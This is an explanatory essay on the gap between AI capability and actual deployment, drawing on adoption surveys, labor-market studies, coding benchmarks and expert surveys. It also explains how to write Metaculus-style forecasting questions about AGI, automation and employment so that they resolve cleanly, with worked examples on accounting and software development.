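The Mayo Clinic has many AI models, yet its radiology staff is growing, which shows the same gap between using AI and handing the work over to it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports more than 500 AI imaging products cleared for sale in the United States, yet the country has too few radiologists. A hospital counts as an adopter even if it uses just one of these products, to flag urgent scans.

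User counts can also miss automation. If a company's phone line runs entirely on AI, no employee "uses AI" to answer calls. If that system replaced ten employees who used AI daily, the company has more automation but ten fewer users. Gallup's measure could therefore stop rising, or even fall, while AI does more of the work.

Usage logs measure the work more directly. Anthropic matches conversations with its Claude models to the tasks on the US Labor Department's list to see which parts of an occupation people bring to the model. But a task can appear in the logs even if few of the people who do it use Claude for it. If 300 out of 100,000 bookkeepers use Claude to match receipts, the logs show receipt matching as a bookkeeping task that people do with AI, though AI does almost none of it. The logs also miss other companies' models and can't show whether anyone used the answer. Even though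 a few users can put a task in the logs, Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation on the list, according to Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics.

### Jobs in 2026

McCrory also looked for effects on employment and found no significant impact on the US labor market. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that McCrory compared workers in jobs where people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen more in the exposed group. The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, and by September the labor market was regaining momentum, according to Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*.

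Dario Amodei, chief executive of McCrory's employer, Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The 2026 figures are evidence against a rise that early, but his forecast runs until 2030, so they don't settle whether it will happen later.

Young workers seem to have done worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to track employment after ChatGPT's launch. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

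Both findings can be right, because a company can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone if it stops hiring. A graduate who would have got the job may find different work or stay at university, and either way she isn't unemployed. If she looks for work but has never had a job, US statisticians don't assign her to an occupation, because they classify unemployed people by their last job.

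The numbers are also small. Suppose an exposed occupation has a million workers, of whom 80,000 are aged 22 to 25. A 13% drop in employment among them is 10,400 jobs, or about 1% of the occupation. If a quarter of those 10,400 people end up unemployed, the occupation's unemployment rate rises by about a quarter of a percentage point, even if the statistics count all of them under that occupation. Ordinary fluctuations could hide a change of that size.

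The cause of the young workers' losses is less certain. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. Those controls don't rule out a shock specific to junior technical hiring, and the pandemic hiring boom ended at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

Freelance work should react sooner, since a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of about 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while hourly rate became a better predictor. Some of the demand has moved elsewhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork,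 finds larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI.

The RLI projects also come from Upwork. Early in 2026, the best agent could complete only about 4% of those projects to a professional standard, yet demand in the exposed categories had already fallen by 7%. The two figures cover different mixes of work, since much of RLI is multimedia work. Still, a simple explanation consistent with both is that clients who used to hire a freelancer now do the job themselves with a chatbot's help.

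### Software development in both columns

Software development has more data on AI ability and use than almost any other occupation. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 74.1% on the coding test DeepSWE and 53.3% on another, FrontierCode Main. On OpenAI's internal database migrations, the model scores 63.9%, up from 42.7% for its predecessor. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written by early testers, calls it a fully capable AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour.

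Results on private company code are lower. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) tested agents on code licensed from real businesses, using problems that those businesses' engineers work on, such as correcting bills or calculating taxes. The best agent, which ran on Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs, apparently 31 of 80. This figure is rough because the test has only ten tasks, so replacing one could move the score by up to ten percentage points. A lower score makes sense, though, because each company has unwritten conventions that an agent can't have learned from public code.

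According to the Census Bureau figures in Fortune, over 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Heavy use is easiest to see inside the AI companies. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*, reports that OpenAI's coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If the two kinds of workday are comparable, agents supply 3.1 / 4.1, or about 76%, of the total effort.

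Agents can account for 76% of a team's work without having taken over 76% of what its engineers used to do. Suppose a team worked 100 days a month before it had agents, and now works the same 100 days while its agents add 310. The agents' share is 76%, but much of the extra work may be work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that had been infeasible without them.

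The same seven targets that applied to bookkeeping can organize this evidence:

| Target | Evidence on software development | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it once in a test | 53% and 74% on two coding tests | Yes, for many tasks |
| Does it reliably | 39% of runs on private company code | No |
| Does it more cheaply | Under $6 an hour, according to early testers | Probably, where it succeeds |
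| Is on sale | Several companies sell coding agents | Yes |
| Has some users | Over 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI | Yes |
| Does most of the work | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Perhaps in one company, measured by time |
| Has replaced everyone | Companies still employ developers | No |

AI coding tools had some users before they were reliable because developers check the output, often quickly by running the program. The employment data fit this partial use. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found that by July 2025 employment among developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, but found no similar fall among experienced developers, who are better placed to direct AI and check its output.

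### From today's gap to a future lag

A gap between ability and use is a number of percentage points, while a deployment lag is a number of years. If both are rising steadily and use follows the same path as ability some years later, then

gap = yearly rise in ability × lag.

Suppose the share of tasks that machines can do rises by 20 points a year, and use follows one year behind. The gap is then 20 points. If the rise speeds up to 40 points a year and the lag stays at one year, the gap grows to 40 points. A wider gap therefore doesn't by itself show that companies have become slower to adopt. RLI's top score rose by about 25 points between mid-2026 and November, so forecasters should expect the gap to be widening at the moment, whatever the lag.

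To measure the lag directly, a forecaster needs to know when AI became able to do a task and when people began using it for that task. In one small case, Epoch's researchers removed a basic charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and by October 2026 they had partly automated that step in their daily work. The lag was a few months at most. But Epoch is a small organization full of AI experts, it doesn't need a regulator's approval to make a chart, and anyone there can see whether the chart is right. A hospital or a tax office would probably take much longer.

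Most of the adoption and employment data describe the response to weaker systems than those now on sale. McCrory's national unemployment figure is from June 2026, around the time the best RLI score was 15.8% or lower. Even if every client had switched to machines as soon as they could do a project, people would have kept most of that work. We would therefore expect no visible job losses whether the lag was long or nonexistent, so their absence doesn't help a forecaster choose between those assumptions for a machine that passes 90% of projects.

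The same problem affects estimates of adoption speed. Fitting a diffusion curve to the years since 2022 means treating AI as one product that gradually reached more firms, but the product changed several times. Some firms adopted late because they were slow, and others because earlier models couldn't do their work. Only the slow firms' delay is a lag between ability and use, and that lag may carry over to future systems.

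Test scores that overstate ability blur this distinction further. A forecaster who believes that agents can do 74% of programming tasks will think companies are slow if they hand over far fewer. But if the true figure for the companies' own code is closer to 39%, many of them are declining a tool that doesn't yet work for them. The remaining lag would then be shorter than it looks, although agents would reach full ability later than the forecaster thinks. Price also makes low use harder to interpret. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and a firm that turns it down for that reason may adopt it as soon as the price falls.

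Data from early adopters can understate the lag between ability and use for other groups. Programmers face few of the legal and organizational obstacles to adoption, so a lag measured on them is probably too short for nurses or judges.

For software, a forecaster could start by measuring agents' success rate on private company code and the share of code changes that companies accept from agents without rewriting them. She could repeat both measurements every six months, using the same kinds of tasks and companies for each. The time between the dates when the two figures passed 50% would be a deployment lag, at least for that kind of programming.

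## Writing questions that resolve on ability or on use

To forecast those two dates for software, a forecaster has to write down in advance what will count as reaching each one. These rules are the question's resolution criteria. Some prominent claims about AGI have none, so no observation could show that they are wrong. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". In October, the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report* predicted AGI for 2027. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Huang gave no definition or test, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, finds the same gap in Benaich's prediction.

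Benaich grades his own predictions, and when one has several conditions, he counts all of them. Lee reports that of Benaich's ten predictions for the previous year, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. A forecaster can avoid such in-between results by deciding beforehand how to treat a partial success.

### Six decisions before the wording

A question writer can make the necessary decisions in this order:

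1. Choose the row of the ladder, from a single success in a test to the replacement of every worker.
2. Name the human standard, such as the median worker, an expert or any worker at all.
3. Set the share of tasks, companies or jobs, such as half, 90% or all.
4. State the cost limit, how much human supervision the machine may have and whether physical work counts.
5. Name the data source and the last date on which the question can resolve.
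6. Say who decides, and how, if the source ends or people dispute the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a feasibility question that specifies most of these points. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the institute's panel agrees that it exists.

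"Commercially available" puts this question on the ladder's fourth row, because a system that exists only in a lab doesn't count. The human standard is professionals' performance in 2025. Without that date, the standard would keep rising if accountants improved every year by working with AI. The cost limit is looser than in the AI Impacts survey, where machines have to be cheaper than people. A system that costs four times as much as an accountant could qualify, though few employers would have reason to buy it. The definition doesn't mention supervision, so forecasters could disagree about whether a person may correct the system's drafts.

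The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. A forecaster with exactly those answers gives only a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The experts' conditional 75% date is 2065, so linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. A question writer who wants a single unconditional date therefore has to include "never" or "after 2100" among the possible answers.

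Test conditions can matter as much as the threshold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar interactive environments with the organizers' standard setup, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A question that required 90% but didn't specify the setup could have resolved or stayed open depending on which score was used.

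Leading benchmarks also often reach their ceiling within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, so a question that runs for twenty years needs a rule for choosing a successor. Official statistics last longer, but agencies revise them. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, handles this in *For which month will the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) next report* (2025) by using the figures as first reported and stating that "Subsequent revisions will be immaterial."

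### One clause can set the date

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has long-running questions about AI's abilities and about economic changes that AI might cause. In each of the four questions below, one clause probably affects the date more than the others do.

| Question | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Governing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Learning one video game in under 100 hours |
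| First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Assembling a model car |
| World output 30% above its earlier peak | January 2055 | December 2035 to 2123 | The growth has to come in a single year |
| US labor-force participation below 10% | March 2072 | August 2043 to 2197 | People looking for work count as participating |

All four are still open. The dates for the two AI questions are the latest from Metaculus, and the output forecast is from October 2025.

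*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires one system to pass four tests. It must hold a conversation good enough to win a particular Turing-test prize, which has since ended, and work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using images of the pages, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The system must be unified, so developers can't just attach a game-playing program to a chatbot.

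The mathematics test is now far too easy. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of research-level problems. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and attributes its remaining open to the game. Companies that build language models have little commercial reason to teach one an old video game under these rules, and a program that only plays games can't take the SAT. The date therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the test. If a system could already pass, and each year there were an even chance that someone tried it and published the result, the median wait would be one year, however much AI improved.

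The forecasts fit this explanation. In October 2025 the median for weakly general AI was 17 October 2027, and it has since moved only about six weeks earlier. Over the same period, the median for general AI moved from June 2033 to November 2030. This isn't proof, because a date only two years away has less room to move earlier.

An older wording of the question, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can't easily check what a company trained its model on, and training data that covers much of the internet probably includes more than ten. A 2026 copy of the question no longer has this limit. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two experts decide.

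Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria for general AI. The system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose it
- assemble a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
- answer 90% of a large set of exam questions correctly
- solve a set of programming problems

The criterion requires the system to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough to meet it, so it belongs on the ladder's lowest row.

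The model car requirement probably determines this date because it needs a capable robot as well as capable software. Metaculus can accept a "sufficiently similar demonstration", so the date also depends on how lenient its administrators are. In the Turing test, a judge could expose a commercial AI model by requesting something its developer has trained it to refuse, even if the model could otherwise imitate a person perfectly.

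These tests can mislead in both directions. Software might be able to do every office job years before a robot can build the Ferrari. A system could pass all four tests once and still be unable to keep a company's books for a month. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, gives a 76% chance that the Metaculus question will resolve on a system that the market's creator wouldn't call AGI. Only a handful of people have traded on it, so the figure is weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable.

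The Forecasting Research Institute's question does not require a robot, but its median date is much later than that of the Metaculus question on general AI. The Metaculus median was September 2032 in March 2026, the month before the institute began its survey, while the survey median was 2050. The superforecasters on the institute's panel gave 2047, so forecasting skill is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The Metaculus question requires an AI to pass four tests once, which is a smaller achievement than outperforming strong professionals in every office occupation, as the institute's question requires.

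A question that covers several tasks doesn't have to require success on all of them. AGI Society describes a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who treat success on any eight as strong evidence of general ability. Suppose machines have an 80% chance of mastering each task by a given year, independently of the others. The chance of mastering all ten is then 11%, compared with 68% for at least eight. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

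### Questions that resolve on economic statistics

The output question resolves when world GDP, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any previous year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If output fell from 100 to 70 during a war and recovered to 95 the next year, the economy would have grown by 36% in that year but would still be smaller than before the war.

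Requiring 30% growth in a single year makes the forecast date later. An economy that quadruples in twenty years grows by about 7.2% a year, so machines could take over most of the world's work without the question ever resolving. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* uses the same threshold and gives a 25% chance before 2035, close to the Metaculus forecast, which reaches 25% at the end of 2035.

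In October 2025, the Metaculus medians for general AI and for this growth were almost 22 years apart, but forecasters who estimated the delay directly, with a growth threshold of 25%, gave a median of only 3.4 years. The lower threshold probably explains little of that difference. Most of the 22 years could instead reflect doubt that the growth will happen at all. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gives only a 58% chance of 30% growth in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. Even if human-level AI arrived today, the probability that such growth had occurred would not reach 50% until it had occurred in about 86% of the futures that make up that 58% (0.50 / 0.58 ≈ 0.86). People who estimate the delay directly may be thinking only of futures in which the growth happens.

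The Metaculus question *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?* uses a rate that counts everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Suppose machines leave only 5 of every 100 adults in work. If 40 of the others keep looking for jobs, the participation rate is 45%. If the government pays everyone a comfortable income and nobody looks for a job, the rate is 5% and the question resolves. The resolution date therefore depends heavily on welfare policy. The employment-to-population ratio would be 5% in both cases, so it better measures how many people still work.

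That ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to machines. Metaculus' *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low* (2023) sets its threshold at 51.3%, which the United States reached because of the pandemic. The question covers a fall "due to AI or otherwise", so nobody has to prove the cause, but another pandemic could make it resolve yes.

Requiring proof of the cause can make a question hard to resolve. Resolving Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* may require waiting until 2031 for the data and then for economists to agree on what caused the growth. Leaving out "due to AI" would have been worse, because an accounting change could then resolve the question YES even if AI contributed nothing. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved assets there.

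The main employment questions in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* don't mention AI. Metaculus compares the forecasts with a US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projection that employment will grow by about 3% over the next decade. Metaculus uses that projection to represent a world with little or no AI, but the BLS already includes some effects of AI, so the comparison probably understates AI's influence.

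A pair of forecasts with and without further progress is more useful. On 5 December 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that US employment would be 2.2% lower in 2035 than in 2025, or 0.7% higher if AI benchmark scores stagnate. The difference of about three percentage points is a rough estimate of the effect forecasters expect from further improvement, though the two groups of forecasters aren't identical. It doesn't measure AI's total effect, because companies would keep adopting existing systems even if benchmark scores stagnated. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* also lists the possibility that AI could become cheaper even if its abilities stopped improving.

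Statistics for a single occupation can mislead because employers can move work between job titles. The background to Manifold's *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%* mentions that software developers and analysts already do some programming tasks. The official number of "computer programmers" could therefore fall while the number of people writing software stayed the same.

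Combining occupations in one question can hide a decline in one of them. One Manifold question was about whether US employment of writers and designers would fall by 5% in two years. In the first year, the number of writers fell by 3.3%, but the combined total rose by 0.5% because the number of designers grew. Anyone writing a question about AI's effect on writing jobs should therefore track writers separately.

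Official figures can also arrive late or not at all. According to Manifold, the BLS publishes its occupation data after a delay of about eleven months, so a question about May 2025 can't resolve until spring 2026. Manifold traders also learned that the United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025, because nobody collected the data during the federal government shutdown. A question that depends on one month's figure needs a rule for a missing month, such as using the next month's figure.

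### When "could" and "all" have no observable date

A survey can include a question about when machines "could" do every occupation, such as the one on full automation of labor (FAOL), because nobody has to resolve it. Someone eventually has to resolve a question on a forecasting site. If courts would never accept a robot judge, companies may never build one, and no observation will show whether they could have.

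Instead of asking whether a system "could" do something, a question writer can require a public demonstration and find somebody to pay for it. The writer can also have a panel vote, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's question. A vote produces a date even if nobody builds the exact system, but that date also depends on who sits on the panel and when it meets.

A forecasting question can be ambiguous even when it names a concrete achievement. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a forecast that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, the author thought the forecast had clearly failed, but then found it harder to score than expected. A proof may be good enough for a journal long before the referees accept it, so the question writer has to choose which of those two events resolves the question.

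A single exception, such as one state that requires a human accountant for one kind of audit, can keep a question about "all accounting" from resolving yes. Setting the threshold at 90% or 95%, or listing the excluded work, avoids this problem.

The writer should also check the arithmetic behind the threshold. Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* can resolve if labor-force participation falls by 50% from 62.5%, and it gives the resulting level as 46.9%. A 50% fall would bring participation to 31.25%, while 46.9% is a fall of only 25%. Participation could reach 46.9% decades before it reaches 31.25%, or never fall to 31.25% at all.

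### Three versions of the accountant question

"When will AI replace accountants?" doesn't specify which accountants, which work or what counts as replacement, and news reports won't settle it. A Manifold question about whether AI would harm some US accountants relied on three news articles, and people disagreed about how to resolve it. One leaned towards yes based on the articles available, while another found little evidence of serious job losses. Someone also said that 1,800 people laid off at Intuit were accountants, though the linked headline referred only to employees.

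A feasibility version could read:

> When will an AI system first pass the following accounting test? The system prepares year-end accounts for 100 US companies with 10 to 499 employees, using real records that were not in its training data. For each company, three licensed accountants with at least five years' experience also prepare the accounts, without AI. Auditors grade all the accounts without knowing who prepared them. The system passes if it is at least as accurate as the middle-ranked accountant for at least 90 of the companies, and if running it costs less than paying one accountant per company. It may send written questions to company staff, but nobody may correct its work. Physical stock checks and legal signatures are not part of the test. The date is the day the test ends, according to a published report by testers with no financial interest in the system. If nobody runs the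 test in a given year, a panel of three accountants and two AI evaluators votes the following January on whether any existing system would have passed. If a majority votes yes, the date is 31 December of the year just ended. The platform names the panel when the question opens and replaces members who leave. The panel also settles disputes. "Not by the end of 2045" is a possible answer.

This question belongs on the ladder's third row because the system has to be reliable and cheaper. The vote is held every year, so a lack of interested testers can't delay the date for long.

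The deployment version replaces the test with what companies actually do:

> In what year will machines first prepare more than half of the year-end accounts of US companies with 10 to 499 employees? A company's accounts count if software prepared them and no person, inside or outside the company, entered, corrected or checked the figures. A signature alone does not disqualify them. Each company has equal weight, whatever its size. The question's sponsor has funded an annual survey of at least 2,000 randomly chosen companies through 2045 and publishes the results by the following 30 June. The question resolves to the first year in which the survey's published estimate exceeds 50%, regardless of later revisions. If the sponsor misses a survey, the next one is used. If it publishes none for three years in a row, the panel from the feasibility question chooses the closest available measure,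 or cancels the question if none is suitable. "Not by the end of 2045" is a possible answer.

Official surveys count companies that use AI at all, so this question needs its own survey, which is expensive but measures who does the work. A sample of 2,000 has a margin of error of about two percentage points when use is near 50%. If use is growing by ten points a year at that stage, that margin equals only a few months of growth.

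Neither version says what will happen to accountants' jobs. A conditional forecast can cover that:

> If an AI system passes the accounting test by 31 December 2030, how many accountants and auditors will the United States employ five years later, as a percentage of the May 2025 number?
>
> The condition holds if the feasibility question's resolution date is no later than the deadline. The employment figure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published occupational estimate for code 13-2011 for May of the fifth calendar year after the resolution date. If the bureau changes its job categories, its conversion table applies. If it publishes no estimate for that month within 18 months, the next available May estimate is used. If no system passes by the deadline, the platform cancels the question and scores nobody.

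The five years start when machines become able to do the work, so a forecaster can concentrate on how employers will respond. The forecast is a percentage because a date by which half of all jobs are lost might reveal little. Metaculus forecasters expect employment among financial specialists, the broader group that includes accountants, to be 9.7% lower in 2035 than in 2025. The middle half of their forecast runs from a 26.8% fall to a 3.6% rise, so a 50% fall lies well outside it.

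The platform could add a matching question on employment in May 2035, conditional on no system passing by 2030. The difference between the two answers wouldn't isolate the effect of accounting software, because a world in which AI passes early may also have a different economy and laws.

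## Asking for ability and use in the same survey

Researchers can ask the same person how likely AI is to reach each level of ability, and then what would happen at each level. This method is called conditional elicitation. Both questions are needed because a forecast of accounting jobs that assumes a system passes a test by 2030 doesn't include the probability that it will pass. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with the method between May 2022 and October 2023, using trees of questions about AI in which each branch assumes a particular answer to an earlier question. The method also covers use, which the two main questions in the AI Impacts survey leave out because both are about feasibility.

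### How the answers combine

If the levels of ability don't overlap and cover every possibility, the overall chance of use is a weighted sum:

P(use) = Σ P(level) × P(use | level).

Suppose Dana and Erik forecast whether machines will close the books for more than half of small companies by 2035. Suppose also that ability has only two levels, so by the end of 2030 machines either can close the books unaided or can't.

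| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do it by 2030 | 60% | 40% |
| Majority use by 2035, if they can | 50% | 20% |
| Majority use by 2035, if they can't | 10% | 5% |
| Majority use by 2035, overall | 34% | 11% |

Dana's total is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. If the survey had asked only for the last row, we would know that the two forecasters are 23 points apart but not why.

Replacing Dana's view of ability with Erik's, while keeping her other answers, lowers her total from 34% to 26%. Ability therefore accounts for 8 points of their disagreement, and the remaining 15 come from what they expect companies to do. Replacing her answers about companies first gives a different split, 20 points for use and 3 for ability, because the answers about ability and use are multiplied together. Averaging both orders gives 5.5 points for ability and 17.5 for use. In either order, Dana and Erik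 should spend their time discussing how companies behave, since more evidence about what bookkeeping software can do would leave most of their disagreement in place.

### What economists expect at each level

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the most thorough use of this design so far. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour. About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The final sample includes 69 economists and 52 AI experts.

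Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outdoes every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

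An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so these scenarios belong on the third row of the bookkeeping ladder. The instructions also stated that the scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay real use.

These are the economists' answers. The first row is an average and the others are medians:

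| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% |

The growth row fits together well. Weighting the three forecasts by the chances in the first row gives

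0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5,

which is what the economists forecast with no scenario assumed. The same sum for work hours in 2030 gives 12.6% instead of 10.1%. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because medians don't have to add up the way averages do.

The rows on work hours come closest to a forecast of deployment, although "assisted" is a much weaker standard than machines doing the work alone. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects it to assist with only about a quarter of working hours that year and 62% in 2050. Superforecasters expect 33% in 2050 under the same scenario.

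Labor force participation changes more than unemployment does. Economists expect 61.0% of adults to be working or looking for work at the start of 2030, or 59.3% in the rapid scenario. For 2050, they expect 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Karger and colleagues apply that 4.2-point difference to about 270 million people and get 11 million fewer people in the labor force, which they round down to 10 million. The slow scenario also includes plenty of automation, so this figure compares a lot of AI with a moderate amount.

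Economists expect growth in the rapid scenario to reach 3.5% a year by the late 2040s, which is high for the United States but below the average for 1951 to 1973. AI experts expect 5.3%. To explain why very capable AI would change growth so little, the economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and many compared AI to electrification and the personal computer.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

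The economist Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people who expect explosive growth and people who expect very little would mostly agree if they could settle how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the spread of the forecasts into parts.

The pooled curve combines curves fitted to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts. Its variance, or spread, reflects each economist's own uncertainty about what will happen, disagreement among economists about how likely rapid progress is, and disagreement about the outcome to expect at a given level of ability.

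| Forecast | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement about ability | Disagreement about outcomes at a given ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 0.3% | 19.4% |
| Labor-force participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Labor-force participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 0.2% | 39.7% |

Disagreement about outcomes is over fifty times as large as disagreement about ability in every row. This counts against Cunningham, but less strongly than it first appears, because part of the imbalance comes from the method. The survey asked for percentiles only in the rapid scenario and with no scenario assumed, so the researchers had to merge slow and moderate into one level. If two economists disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate, they disagree about ability, but the table counts this as disagreement about outcomes.

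The published quartiles allow a rough check that keeps all three scenarios separate. Suppose an economist who is pessimistic about ability puts 60% on the slow scenario and 6.7% on the rapid one, while an optimist puts 16.8% on slow and 20% on rapid. If both use the median growth forecasts from the table above, their totals are 2.3% and 2.6%, about 0.35 points apart. If two economists instead both use the average probabilities, but one is at the lower quartile for growth in every scenario and the other is at the upper quartile, their totals are 2.0% and 2.9%, about 0.87 points apart. Squaring the two differences, to make them comparable with variances, gives a ratio of about 6 to 1. So economists seem to disagree more about effects than about ability, but probably by much less than the published split implies.

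The largest column shows each economist's own uncertainty. Even if all 69 agreed with one another, most of the spread in the growth forecasts would remain.

### A share of panelists reported as a probability

Some of the same researchers run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute that surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked about both ability and use. On ability, for example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. On use, they asked about students' use of AI and about AI's electricity demand. Electricity demand is an indirect measure of use because training a model takes electricity even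 if nobody uses it. The researchers dropped the question about students from their analysis because too many respondents had misunderstood it.

LEAP doesn't ask for adoption at each level of ability, so its answers can't be combined the way Dana's can. It does include the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, but the report originally misdescribed the results. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, so the 23% was a forecast of how a panel would vote.

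Yarrow Bouchard, who found the error, had first raised other objections in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Bouchard wrote that even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious and that the report sometimes left out the words "best matching". Those words matter because someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose it. The institute quickly agreed to restore them. On 14 November 2025, Bouchard added the exact wording of the question to the post and pointed out that the report treated the predicted shares of panelists as probabilities. After trying several times to get this point across, Bouchard passed it to another forum writer, who worked through the arithmetic and discussed it with Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger at the institute.

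Three questions had become mixed up. The main text described the panelists' probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and in the survey, panelists were asked to estimate the share of the panel that would choose it. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid", with a 90% chance that it is the most common choice. If it doesn't happen, she expects 15% of the panel to choose it, with a 10% chance that it is the most common choice.

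| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 10% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5% |

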